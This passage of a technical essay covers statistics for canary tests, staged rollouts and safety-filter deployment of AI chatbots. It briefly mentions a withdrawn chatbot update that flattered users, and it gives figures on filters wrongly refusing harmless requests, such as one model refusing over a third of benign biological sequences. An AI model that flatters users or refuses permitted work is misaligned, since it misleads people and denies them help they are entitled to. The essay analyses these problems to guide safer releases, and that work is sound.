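Eight events in 50,000 conversations is 16 per 100,000, which is above the break-even rate of 15. The team still deploys because combining this count with the forecast gives an estimate below break-even, although there is a 38% chance that the true rate is above 15. That risk is acceptable if the team wants the best average outcome. If 15 per 100,000 is instead a hard limit, and the team wants to be 95% sure of staying below it, it should deploy only if it sees 4 events or fewer.

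To value the canary in advance, the team needs the probability of each count. For a given rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, which is standard for rare, independent events. Averaging over the gamma prior gives an expected count of 5 and an 83% chance of 8 or fewer. Without a canary, the team would deploy, because the forecast is below the break-even rate. The canary's value therefore comes from the 17% chance of a count of 9 or more, which would change that decision.

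Averaged over all cases, a canary of 50,000 conversations is worth as much as preventing 0.75 events per 100,000 later conversations, after subtracting the benefits users lose when the team withdraws the version. Over the whole horizon, that is about 750 events, or $750,000 at $1,000 each. Knowing the true rate in advance would be worth 1.09 events per 100,000, so even this small canary captures 69% of the possible gain.

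The best canary size is much larger, about 1.5 million. This figure comes from the large-horizon approximation used earlier for average quality, with s² set to the break-even rate because the variance of a rare yes-or-no outcome almost equals its rate. The larger canary is worth about $1.05 million. It also makes the forecast almost irrelevant, because the team would deploy if it saw 226 events or fewer, a rate of at most 15.07 per 100,000.

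These values assume that the forecast is never badly wrong. The earlier mixture prior gives a 5% chance that the expected rate is ten times the forecast. With that prior, the limit for a canary of 50,000 is still 8 events, but the expected rate before the test rises from 10 to 14.5 per 100,000, almost the break-even rate. The canary is then worth about 5 events per 100,000, more than six times as much as before. Most of a small canary's value can therefore come from catching uncommon but large forecasting failures.

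### What a clean record shows

If a canary ends with no harmful events in n trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the true rate at about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np = 3. Any rate above 3/n would produce no events less than 5% of the time. A Bayesian analysis that starts with all rates equally likely also gives a limit of about 3/n.

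By this rule, 300,000 clean conversations are enough to put the rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. But for a defect at that rate, the recommended canary under the hidden-defect model was 690,000 conversations, because a 5% chance of missing the defect is too high when almost 100 million conversations will follow. If the version is defective, the expected number of harmful events is 53 with the smaller canary and 8 with the larger one.

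A medical pilot in Utah is a much smaller example of the rule. In October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to issue first prescriptions for acne treatments. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two physicians must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then prescribes directly for up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system refers to a clinician. Before each reduction in oversight, the AI must reach 95% agreement with physicians, no patient can have had a serious adverse event, and the state must approve in writing.

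If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the rule of three puts the rate below 3%. This is weak evidence about the AI acting alone, because the physicians can stop a dangerous prescription before it reaches a patient. If none of the next 500 patients has a serious event, the rule would put the rate below 0.6%. But even if the AI caused a serious event in 1 patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none among the 500.

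The agreement target is easier to check, because disagreements are more common. An AI with a true agreement rate of 90% would have only a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100, and one with a rate of 93% would have a 29% chance. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports the company's figure of more than 96% agreement in real cases. At exactly 96%, the AI would still miss the target about one time in five. Testing on the first 100 patients can therefore identify a poor prescriber, but it can't reliably distinguish a good one from one slightly below the target.

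In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's chief medical adviser also points to more than 10,000 cases tested before the launch. Such cases can show how often the AI and physicians would make the same choice, but not how patients would react to the treatments the AI recommended, unless patients took them.

Whether 500 patients are enough depends on how many more people will use the service. If 50,000 eventually did, the hidden-defect formula would recommend testing about 620 for a harm that affects 1 patient in 100, and about 3,850 for one that affects 1 in 1,000. The pilot's stages are about the right size for fairly common harms but too small for rarer ones. The small size is easier to defend for acne than for most conditions, because the AI can prescribe only topical treatments and the pilot, according to ASCO AI in Oncology, excludes severe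 acne.

Patients also have some protection if the tests miss a problem. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to exclude liability for physical or medical harm from the AI's prescriptions. This gives the company a financial reason to keep looking for rare harms after oversight loosens.

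### Building confidence from past safe operation

Developers of self-driving cars also have to rule out very rare harms. US drivers have about one fatality per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, developers would need about 300 million fatality-free miles to show that a self-driving car is at least as safe. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a similar figure of 275 million. A Bayesian analysis can reduce this to 69 million, but only for an assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than the target.

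Bishop and colleagues suggest that the operator show only that an accident is unlikely over a limited period, such as the next year, rather than that the long-run accident rate is low enough. They call the amount of further operation that keeps the chance of an accident below an accepted level the "confidence horizon". Each period of safe operation extends this horizon, which allows more operation and so provides more evidence. They call this process "confidence bootstrapping".

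The calculation needs a prior, but few assessors can justify a complete one. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, the method that Bishop and colleagues use, requires only a partial prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives the example of an assessor who is 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 but has no view on the exact shape of the distribution. Many priors fit that belief, and the method uses whichever leads to the least favourable conclusion.

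A simple case shows how this works. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a new version has no defect, and knows nothing about how often a defective one would cause harm. If the harm rate of a defective version is q, then after n clean conversations the chance that the next m will also be clean is

[0.9 + 0.1e^(−q(n + m))] / [0.9 + 0.1e^(−qn)].

The assessor tries every possible q and keeps the lowest result. A very high q would already have caused an event, and a very low q is unlikely to cause one later, so the lowest result comes from a q in between.

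| Further conversations, as a multiple of those already completed safely | Largest possible chance of a harmful event |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 7.3% |
| 99 | 9.5% |

The risk depends only on the ratio of future to past conversations. An operator who accepts a 2.6% risk can therefore let the system handle as many more conversations as it has already handled safely, however many that is.

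The last row is for a canary of 1 million conversations, with 99 million still to come. A clean result lowers the worst-case chance of a later harmful event only from 10% to 9.5%. The worst case is a defect that affects about 1 in 21 million conversations, which would probably cause no event in the canary but about five afterwards. A clean 1% canary is strong evidence against a defect that affects 1 in 100,000 conversations, but almost no evidence that the release will never cause harm.

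The argument assumes that each use of the system is an independent trial with the same probability of an accident, which Bishop and colleagues consider a tolerable approximation when accidents are rare. They also show that a growing fleet reaches its confidence horizon sooner because it covers the same number of miles in less time. A chatbot would reach a confidence horizon of 10 million conversations in six days at the running example's pace, or in three days if traffic doubled.

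Independence is harder to defend for conversations. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that, after many failure-free tests, assuming independence can give the most optimistic conclusion consistent with the assessor's beliefs. Without the assumption, more failure-free tests can eventually reduce confidence that the failure rate is low.

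This can happen if failures come in clusters. In a long enough test, a system with rare, independent failures will almost certainly fail at least once, while a system with clustered failures may not, even if its overall failure rate is higher. A very long clean record can therefore make it more likely that the system is the second kind. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that the problem disappears if the system may have no faults, because a perfect system would also produce an endless clean record. In the paper's example, an assessor is 70% sure that a simple safety system for a nuclear reactor has no faults. Few people would give a large language model a similar chance of having none.

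The system also has to stay the same, because if a developer changes the model every few weeks, the clean record belongs to earlier versions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions that carry over some evidence from before a change, for example when the assessor can assume the change was an improvement. AI developers can seldom assume this, since they usually run the canary to find out whether the new version is an improvement.

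### Catastrophic harms

A canary is less useful for more severe harms, because it has to rule out a lower rate of harm. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 billion and the new version's benefit is 2 cents per conversation. The release is worthwhile only if it adds less than one catastrophe per 50 billion conversations. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take 150 billion conversations without a catastrophe. That is 1,500 times the running example's horizon, or about 250 years of traffic.

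Even a canary of that size would be the wrong tool, because it detects a defect only when the harm happens. A few wrong answers about refunds are acceptable if catching them protects everyone else, but the developer needs to prevent even the first biological attack.

Simulated conversations avoid this problem because no user sees the answers, but a simulation can also be too small to catch a rare failure. In OpenAI's example, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10%), so developers still need red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke the failure. A red team can try thousands of variations on the most dangerous requests instead of waiting for a rare one to arrive by chance, although its results don't show how often real users would make such requests.

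Other industries have faced this problem for decades. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, which no affordable test programme could demonstrate. Bishop and colleagues explain that, for design faults such as software bugs, Western regulators require evidence that the developers followed strict design and checking practices, rather than statistical proof that the target is met. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good development and for independent checks, including statistical tests. Those tests are feasible partly because each safety system is one of several layers of defence, so no single system needs an extremely low failure rate.

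Evidence about design can also be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, point to the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as systems whose safety assessments proved badly mistaken. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, and believes that if this is wrong, it fails at most once in 1,000. The upper limit on the chance of failure at the next use is

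0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

or about 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the claimed rate, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong. Claiming one failure in a trillion instead would make no practical difference, but becoming 99.9% sure of the original claim would cut the limit by a factor of ten. For an AI developer, a second team that independently checks the safety argument may therefore be worth more than another layer of filtering that makes the claimed rate even lower.

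Safe operation lowers the limit too, but slowly. In another of Bishop and colleagues' examples, an assessor who is 80% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses needs 1,000 accident-free uses before the limit falls to 1 in 10,000.

A canary can still help if the catastrophe has a more common warning sign. Suppose a defective model would help with a biological attack in 1 conversation in 100 million, but would give partial answers to dangerous biology questions in 1 in 100,000, and a sound model would never give such answers. A canary of 690,000 conversations would then have a 99.9% chance of revealing the defect, probably before anyone came to harm. Self-driving car researchers call such signs "leading indicators". Examples include near misses and moments when a human driver has to take over. Bishop and colleagues say the main difficulty is working out how these indicators relate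 to real accidents. For catastrophes that have never happened, developers have no accident record to compare the indicators with, so they have to rely on expert judgement.

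## Splitting a rollout into several stages

The calculations so far assume that the team waits for the canary to end, makes one decision and keeps to it. In practice, a team can watch the results as they arrive, return users to the incumbent at any time, and raise the new version's share of traffic in steps. These options change how large the first group should be.

### Stopping at the first harmful event

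The hidden defect described earlier causes harm in a fraction λ of a defective version's conversations. If the team rolls back immediately after the first harmful event, a defective version handles 1/λ conversations on average. If λ is 1 in 100,000, that is 100,000 conversations and one harmful event, compared with 7.9 expected events under the best fixed canary. The planned canary size no longer matters, because the team can stop the canary early or keep monitoring after it ends.

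With instant detection and rollback, the share of traffic doesn't matter either. At the running example's pace, the first event takes about 1.4 hours to appear if everyone has the new version and about six days if 1% of users have it, but the new version handles the same number of conversations in that time. A small share would only delay the benefit of sound versions, so the team should give everyone the new version and keep watching.

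Real rollouts fall short of this in two ways. Rolling back ends the exposure but can't undo the effects of advice users have already followed. And where some harm is normal, the team has to wait for several harmful events.

### Detection lag

The main reason for a small share is the detection lag, the time between a harmful event and the moment exposure stops. During the lag, the defective version goes on to handle

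share × traffic × lag

more conversations. Suppose a large service has 1 million conversations an hour and a defect that causes harm in 1 in 100,000.

| Detection lag | Further conversations at 1% | Further harmful events at 1% | Further conversations at 100% | Further harmful events at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 170 | 0.002 | 17,000 | 0.2 |
| 1 hour | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 million | 10 |
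| 72 hours | 720,000 | 7 | 72 million | 720 |

A full release is nearly as safe as a canary when the lag is one minute, but it causes about 700 more harmful events when the lag is 72 hours.

Even in ordinary software, faults often take hours to appear. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks every code and configuration change as it spreads through the company's servers. Some faults cause crashes at once, while others appear only after hours of traffic. The system can't wait indefinitely for the slower faults, because other changes are queued behind the one being checked.

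When a release looks good on average, a long lag justifies starting with a small share only if the team also limits the losses it will risk. With the prices used earlier, a sound version gains 2 cents per conversation and a defective one loses 10 cents. If 1% of versions are defective, a full release during the 72 hours gains an average of 1.88 cents per conversation, or $1.35 million over 72 million conversations. A team that cares only about the average should therefore release to everyone at once unless the chance of a defect is above one in six. But the full release also carries a 1% chance of about 720 harmful events, and many teams would refuse that risk whatever the average gain.

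### Ramp schedules

A ramp is a series of stages in which the new version's share grows. The rule of three gives a rough guide to how fast it can grow. If a stage lasts one detection lag and has no harmful events in n conversations once all outcomes are in, the rate of harm is probably below 3/n. If the team then multiplies the share by five, the new version will handle about 5n conversations during the next lag, so a defect that the first stage missed would probably cause at most about 15 harmful events. A team that can accept 15 events could go from 1% to 5%, 25% and then 100%, while one that can accept only six should double the share each time.

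With a lag of 72 hours, each of the three stages before full release takes six days, three for the conversations and three for the last outcomes to arrive. The whole ramp then takes 18 days of a 60-day horizon. With a lag of one hour, the whole ramp takes six hours, so faster detection is worth more to a team than finely tuned stages.

LinkedIn found that its ramps were needlessly slow. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) reports that the company ran more than 5,000 experiments a year, and that the average one went through four ramps of about six days each. Staff spent about as long at 5% of users as at 50%, although the two stages serve different purposes. A long test on a small share of users can also lose more revenue than a short test on a larger share, though many staff believed the smaller share was always safer for revenue. In the paper's example, a change lowers revenue by 1%. Testing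 it for two weeks at 10% loses 1.4% of a day's revenue and still fails to detect the drop, whereas testing it for two days at 50% loses 1% and is enough to detect it.

The speed, quality and risk framework has two main phases. In the first, the share of users on the new version rises through some of the steps 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% as fast as the risk allows. In the second, it stays at 50% for at least a week, because an equal split gives the most precise comparison between two groups. (If the old version's performance is already well known, an equal split has no such advantage, because putting more users on the new version always gives more information.) Two optional phases follow. One checks that servers can carry the load, and the other keeps a small group on the old version to measure long-term effects.

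The risk of moving to a given share is

size of the effect × fraction of users the change affects × share.

If a change moves a metric by 2% among the tenth of users it affects, releasing it to 25% of all users moves the overall metric by 0.05%. The owner of each metric sets the largest movement they would tolerate for a day. A statistical test compares the risk with this limit every day, and the result determines whether the recommendation is to expand the rollout, hold it or stop it. If the result is still unclear after seven days, the recommendation is to expand.

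Xu and colleagues replayed the method on data from 484 past experiments. It moved 71% of them to the 50% stage in a median of 12 days, about half the time they had actually taken. At the 5% stage, it recommended moving 58% of experiments up after one day, and a full week of data led to the same recommendation in all of those cases. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because undecided cases also count as moving up after a week. The replay also measured time saved, not harm to users, so it can't show whether the faster ramps were as safe.

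### A budget for losses

*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) replaces fixed stage sizes with a five-step algorithm that calculates the size of each stage from the results so far. The team first chooses a loss budget, the most it is willing to lose in total compared with keeping the same users on the incumbent. It also chooses a tolerance, the chance it will accept of exceeding that budget.

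1. Divide the tolerance among the stages. If the total tolerance is δ and there are T stages, each can have 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T). A tolerance of 5% over five stages allows 1.02% for each.
2. Update the posterior for each version's average outcome, and use it to estimate how much the release has lost so far and how uncertain that estimate is.
3. Find the largest next stage that keeps the chance of exceeding the budget within the stage's tolerance. With normally distributed outcomes, this means solving a quadratic equation.
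4. Cap the stage at half of the users who arrive during it. If no size meets the limit, give the new version to nobody.
5. Run the stage and return to step 2.

The first stage is easy to work out by hand. Let s be 0.5, τ be 0.01 and the prior mean be zero, with a well-known incumbent, as in the example about average quality. The team's budget is 1,000 lost successes, meaning requests that the incumbent would have resolved and the new version doesn't. Before any data arrive, the loss over m conversations has a mean of zero and a variance of

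m(s² + s²) + m²τ² = 0.5m + 0.0001m².

The first term is luck in individual conversations, which enters once for the new version and once for what the incumbent would have done. The second is uncertainty about the effect, and it soon dominates because a bad version is bad in every conversation. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so the largest stage satisfies

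1.645 × √(0.5m + 0.0001m²) = 1,000,

which gives about 58,000 conversations.

This is a sixth of the 352,000 that maximise the expected gain over a horizon of 100 million. A single stage of 352,000 would have a 39% chance of losing more than 1,000 successes and would require a budget of about 5,800. The size of the first stage therefore depends on the budget and not on the horizon.

If the team plans five stages and divides the 5% among them, the first stage shrinks to about 41,000. The size of the second stage then depends on the results of the first.

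| Measured effect in the first stage (percentage points) | Largest second stage |
|---|---|
| −1 | 24,000 |
| 0 | 136,000 |
| +1 | no limit except the cap |

If the second stage also shows no difference, the third can include about 187,000 conversations. The three stages then total 364,000, slightly more than the best single canary, so the team gets about as much evidence with a much lower risk of a large loss.

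The extra safety comes with little loss only if the stages are short. With half of all traffic on the new version, 364,000 conversations take about ten hours. If the team spends a full day on each stage, three days pass before the decision, or 5% of the horizon. The team then loses about 20,000 resolved requests on average, 20 times the budget it was trying to protect. Such a schedule makes sense only if the team cares far more about avoiding losses it causes than about getting the gains sooner.

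Li and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulated releases with ten stages of 500 users, allowing a 5% chance of exceeding the budget. Across four kinds of outcome, including yes-or-no results and fat-tailed ones, the releases exceeded the budget only about 1.2% of the time, so the algorithm was more cautious than required. It failed to control the risk in a fifth case, in which the new version grew worse at every stage, because it sizes each stage on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. An AI model whose harm builds up as users come to depend on it would be such a case.

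They also simulated a six-stage LinkedIn release from its summary statistics. LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen their schedule without an explicit budget, but it roughly matched the algorithm's schedule when part of the algorithm's budget was held back for later stages. The match is only weak evidence that the staff followed a similar logic, because other settings gave different schedules. A version of Thompson sampling did worse in the same simulations. It ignored the budget and, depending on one tuning parameter, either started too aggressively or moved too slowly.

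The main change from LinkedIn's earlier framework is that all stages share one loss budget. The earlier limit applies to each day separately, so a version that stays just below it can go on causing losses for weeks. The earlier framework also moves to a larger stage after seven days without a clear result, whereas under a loss budget more uncertainty means a smaller next stage. A shared budget is safer for a release that might do serious harm, but the earlier framework is better suited to a company that watches more than a hundred metrics at once. Li and colleagues sketch an extension of their method to several metrics and report only preliminary simulations of it.

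### Looking at the results more than once

A team that monitors a canary test as it runs needs a rule for when a result is bad enough to act on. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because its 5% false positive rate holds only if the team checks the results once. Each additional check makes it more likely that random variation will cross the threshold. In simulations by Schultzberg and Frånberg, a team that checked after every observation, up to 5,000 per group, wrongly declared one of two identical versions better 30.3% of the time.

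Always-valid tests keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, however often the team checks the results. The review *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains them with a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each new result, at odds that would be fair if the new version were no different from the incumbent. If there is no difference, no betting strategy can raise the gambler's average balance above $1. The chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most one in 20, since otherwise the gambler could stop at $20 and come out ahead on average. A team that raises the alarm when this imaginary balance reaches $20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, even if it checks after every conversation.

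The running example shows how this works for a rare harm. The incumbent causes 3 harmful events per 100,000 conversations, and the team wants to catch a new version that causes 15. The gambler's winnings after k events in n conversations are

5^k × e^(−0.00012n),

where 5 is the ratio of the two rates and 0.00012 is the difference between them. Each event multiplies the winnings by five, and quiet periods slowly reduce them. The team should roll back if it sees three events within the first 15,000 conversations, four within 29,000 or five within 42,000, and each further event extends the limit by about 13,400. A version with the higher rate would set off the alarm after about 30,000 conversations on average, having caused four or five events.

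This protection requires more observations. Schultzberg and Frånberg found that when the versions differed by 0.2 standard deviations, an always-valid test needed about 500 observations per group, compared with 185 for the team that peeked. The fairer comparison is with group-sequential tests, which medical trials have long used. These fix the maximum size in advance, and the common form requires very strong evidence at the early looks. With at most 1,000 observations per group, a group-sequential test with 14 looks detected the difference 99.6% of the time and an always-valid test 94.1%. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) finds that this gap depends on how often the monitors look, and that the always-valid test does better when they look continuously. A rollout with five planned stages could therefore use a group-sequential test to decide whether to move to the next stage, and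 an always-valid test for an alarm that runs all the time.

The choice of test also affects the detection lag. Netflix used to apply single-look tests to canaries of its streaming software, and some staff ran them repeatedly in the hope of catching faults early. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that an always-valid test caught a slowdown after about 65 seconds and a fault that stopped videos from playing after 11 seconds. The old approach would have taken 30 minutes or more. At 10,000 canary conversations an hour, a fault would reach about 30 people in 11 seconds and 5,000 in 30 minutes.

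Lindon and colleagues also compare whole distributions instead of averages, because a release can make the longest delays longer without changing the average. Similarly, a new chatbot version could make the worst answers worse without changing the average quality. Lindon and colleagues' test has a second stopping rule, which passes the release once any remaining difference is almost certainly too small to matter. Without such a rule, the canary test of a sound version could run forever.

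A team that decides by the posterior mean has less need of always-valid tests. Checking the results early doesn't distort the posterior, and if the prior is sound, more chances to act can only improve the expected result. But this protection depends on the prior. Schultzberg and Frånberg tried a flat prior, which treats huge effects as no less likely than small ones. When they stopped once the new version was 95% likely to be better, the false-positive rate was again 30.3%. Always-valid tests are therefore most useful when a team doesn't trust its prior.

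False alarms also accumulate over stages. If each of five stages has a 12.1% chance of a false alarm, a sound release has only a 52% chance of passing all five. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 2.7% per stage raises that chance to 87%. Meta's checks had these false-positive rates before and after a year of improvements, although KL and colleagues don't report them per stage. They found that engineers stop investigating a check that often raises false alarms. Some of Meta's noisiest checks ran on groups too small to measure anything reliably, so the company lets staff switch a check off for the smallest stages. An AI team could likewise check only for crashes and blatant harms at the 1% stage, and judge average quality later.

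### When outcomes arrive late

Frequent checks help only if the outcomes arrive while the team can still act on them. *A Bayesian decision-theoretic model of sequential experimentation with delayed response* (Chick, Forster and Pertile, 2017) works out the best policy for a medical trial in which each result arrives after a fixed delay. At first, doctors recruit patients but have no results. Then results start to arrive while recruitment continues, and after each one the doctors compare the value of recruiting another pair of patients with the value of stopping. Once they stop recruiting, they wait for the remaining results before choosing a treatment.

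Depending on the delay and on how promising the new treatment looks, the best policy is to run no trial, a trial of fixed size, or a trial that can stop early. The policy calls for a fixed size when the delay is so long that recruitment would end before the first result. For a canary, the number of conversations without a known outcome is again share × traffic × lag. If the outcome is whether users are still active 30 days later, a 10% canary at the running example's pace has 5 million conversations before the first outcome arrives. A canary of 352,000 is therefore complete long before any evidence could justify stopping it early. Even if it takes all traffic and finishes in five hours, the decision has to wait 30 days, which is half the horizon. For such outcomes, finding a faster measure that predicts them would help far more than choosing a better size.

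Results that are already on their way have value too. Suppose a team pauses its rollout after seeing the outcomes of 10,000 conversations, while another 40,000 have yet to report. The prior counts as 2,500 more, so the share of the remaining variance that the late outcomes will remove is

40,000/(12,500 + 40,000) = 76%.

Unless the early results are very bad, the team should wait for the rest before it rejects the version for good.

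Early outcomes can also favor the worse version. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) simulates 500 users whose purchases come sooner under the new version but are smaller and less frequent, so the new version looks better at first but ends up worse. The same might happen with a chatbot that flatters its users, as OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update did, if ratings arrive before complaints.

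Lindon and Kallus's method estimates what the total so far would have been if everyone had used one version or the other, and its error limits hold at every moment. When they applied it to a real canary in which devices slowly ran out of memory and crashed, it detected the increase in crashes almost immediately. But a valid estimate of today's total doesn't show what the total will be next month, so they don't recommend declaring an early winner. They suggest that many teams should keep monitoring until every user has completed a period fixed in advance. A team can still roll back early if the harm so far is serious enough.

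### One decision or continuous adaptation

The limit of staging is continuous adaptation, in which software adjusts the new version's share after every result. This can add little over a long horizon. The best single canary for 100 million conversations already captures 99.3% of the attainable gain, so even perfect adaptation could add only about 2,800 resolved requests. Over a horizon of 10,000 conversations, a single canary loses 47% of the gain, so adaptation could add proportionally much more.

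A few planned stages are also easier to audit than continuous adaptation. In LinkedIn's automated system, engineers approve the plan before the ramp starts and nobody can edit it afterwards, so an auditor can later compare the plan with what happened. With continuous adaptation, the auditor would have to reconstruct every result and every change of share. Simplicity also matters to the people who use these systems. Before LinkedIn introduced its framework, staff used more than 300 different ramp sequences in one year, and KL and colleagues found that most teams at Meta never changed the default check they started with.

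A ramp is also more stable for users, because each person moves from the old version to the new one only once unless the team rolls back. Software that chooses a version at every visit could give someone a different chatbot from one day to the next. The operator can prevent this by fixing each person's version, but then the software can adapt only the versions it assigns to new users.

Changing the new version's share of traffic can also distort the comparison. Suppose both versions resolve 50% of requests on a weekday and 60% on a weekend day, and the new version's share rises from 10% on the weekday to 50% on the weekend day. With equal traffic on both days, the new version's overall success rate is 58.3% and the incumbent's is 53.6%, although they perform identically. Comparing the versions within each day removes the error. This is easy with a few stages but harder when the share changes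 constantly. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that canary methods for machine-learning models have had little formal study under such shifts in conditions. The problem is worse when the developer has retrained the model on recent data, because the shift may have corrupted the new version too.

The middle course is to plan a few stages, decide at the end of each, and keep monitoring after full release. Monitoring lets the team correct a wrong release but not a wrong rejection, because a rejected version produces no more data. So when the evidence is balanced and the possible harm is mild and reversible, the team should lean towards release, or at least keep a small share of users on the new version while gathering more data.

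## Rolling out a safety fix when waiting also does harm

During a canary test of a safety fix, users who stay on the incumbent remain exposed to the harm that the fix would prevent, whereas in a quality release they miss an improvement at worst. In the running example, the incumbent causes 3 harmful events per 100,000 conversations, or about 50 a day. Suppose the team expects a new filter to prevent 30 of these each day. If it gives the filter to 1% of users for a week, about 208 preventable events happen among the other 99%.

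The team may still be right to wait, because the filter might not work or might cause harm itself. How long the team can justify waiting depends mostly on how sure it already is that the filter will do more good than harm.

### The longest wait a canary can justify

Let m be the expected gain per conversation from the fix, after subtracting the harm from its mistakes, and let τ be the spread of the prior on that gain. If one day's traffic is one unit, deploying the fix fully at once has an expected gain of H × m over H days.

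The alternative most favourable to waiting is a canary so small that almost nobody gets the fix, yet so informative that the team knows the true effect after T days. The team then deploys only if the effect is positive. With a normal prior, the average gain per unit after that decision is

m + τL(z), where z = m/τ and L(z) = φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z)).

With φ and Φ defined as before, the term τL is the average loss that the team avoids by rejecting harmful fixes. Waiting leaves only H − T days to benefit, so it gains (H − T)(m + τL). This equals H × m when

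T = H × τL/(m + τL).

Dymock and colleagues use the same comparison to decide whether a medical trial should continue.

The table uses a horizon of 90 days, since a filter often outlasts the model it first protected.

| m/τ | Chance that the fix does more harm than good | Longest justified wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 26 days |
| 1 | 16% | 6.9 days |
| 1.5 | 7% | 41 hours |
| 2 | 2.3% | 9 hours |
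| 3 | 0.1% | 17 minutes |

These are break-even times, so a team that waits the full 6.9 days does no better on average than one that commits at once. A real canary leaves some uncertainty. If it removes only half of the prior variance, the break-even time at m/τ = 1 drops from 6.9 days to 2.2 days.

A larger canary raises the limit because more people have the fix during the wait. If a share f of the expected gain arrives during that time, the m in the denominator becomes (1 − f)m. With half of all users on the fix and a perfectly informative test, the limit at m/τ = 1 is 12.9 days.

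### When the team can withdraw the fix

The formula treats committing as final. If the team can withdraw the fix, it can deploy to everyone, learn the true effect by day T and remove the fix if it is harmful. It then makes the same decision on the same day as a team that waited, but has gained T × m in the meantime. If withdrawal is free and m is positive, no wait is justified on average, although a team with a strict loss budget may still prefer to deploy in stages.

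Withdrawing the filter usually causes problems, because business customers may have adapted their software to it or the company may have to explain publicly why it is removing a protection. If these problems are as bad as losing ten days of the fix's expected benefit, and there is a 16% chance that the fix is harmful, then the expected loss from withdrawal is at most 1.6 days of benefit. The team should therefore wait no longer than 1.6 days.

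Health economists have studied the same choice for new drugs. Vervaart (2024), in *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, contrasts "approval with research", in which patients get the drug while data collection continues, with "only in research", in which the regulator withholds its decision until the data arrive. The second option may be better if approval is hard to reverse or makes further data harder to collect. *The option value of delay in health technology assessment* finds that reversal costs reduce the value of adopting a treatment while still testing it, because reversal is worthwhile less often and brings a smaller gain when it is.

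Regulators often decide before the data are complete. Vervaart reports that NICE, England's drug-appraisal body, assessed 229 cancer drugs between 2011 and 2022. In 69% of these appraisals, fewer than half of the trial participants had died, so estimates of long-term survival relied heavily on extrapolation. A software team can usually reverse its decision much faster than a health service can, so it has a weaker case for waiting.

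### Wrongful refusals and lost quality

A filter does damage whenever it refuses a harmless request. At the earlier prices of $1,000 per harmful event and $1.25 per wrongful refusal, preventing 30 harmful events a day offsets 24,000 wrongful refusals a day, or 1.44% of conversations.

Two of Anthropic's filters against help with weapons of mass destruction fall well below that. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is only 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a successor, run in shadow on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic throughout December 2025, flagged 0.05% of requests. In the running example, 0.38% would mean about 6,300 refusals a day and cancel a quarter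 of the filter's benefit, while 0.05% would mean about 830 and cancel 3%. Both figures overstate the damage if some of the refused requests were harmful.

Claude Fable 5's launch safeguards were much broader. Anthropic said in June 2026 that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. If 5% of conversations were wrongly refused, the cost would be more than three times the value of the 30 prevented events. But Fable 5 passes flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which usually answers them. If the weaker answer costs the user 25 cents instead of $1.25, the break-even rate of false alarms rises from 1.44% to 7.2%, so reducing the harm from false alarms can be as useful as preventing them.

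Average rates hide how unevenly the harm is spread. The first of these filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary chemistry questions but 26% of expert-level ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on screening biological sequences for danger. Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the benign sequences, Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%, and Haiku 4.5 refused almost none. Sonnet 5's extra refusals added little obvious protection, since it refused 83% of the toxins and Opus 4.8 refused 76%, a difference within the margin of error. But Haiku 4.5 refused none of the toxins, so a low refusal rate on benign sequences doesn't prove that a filter works well.

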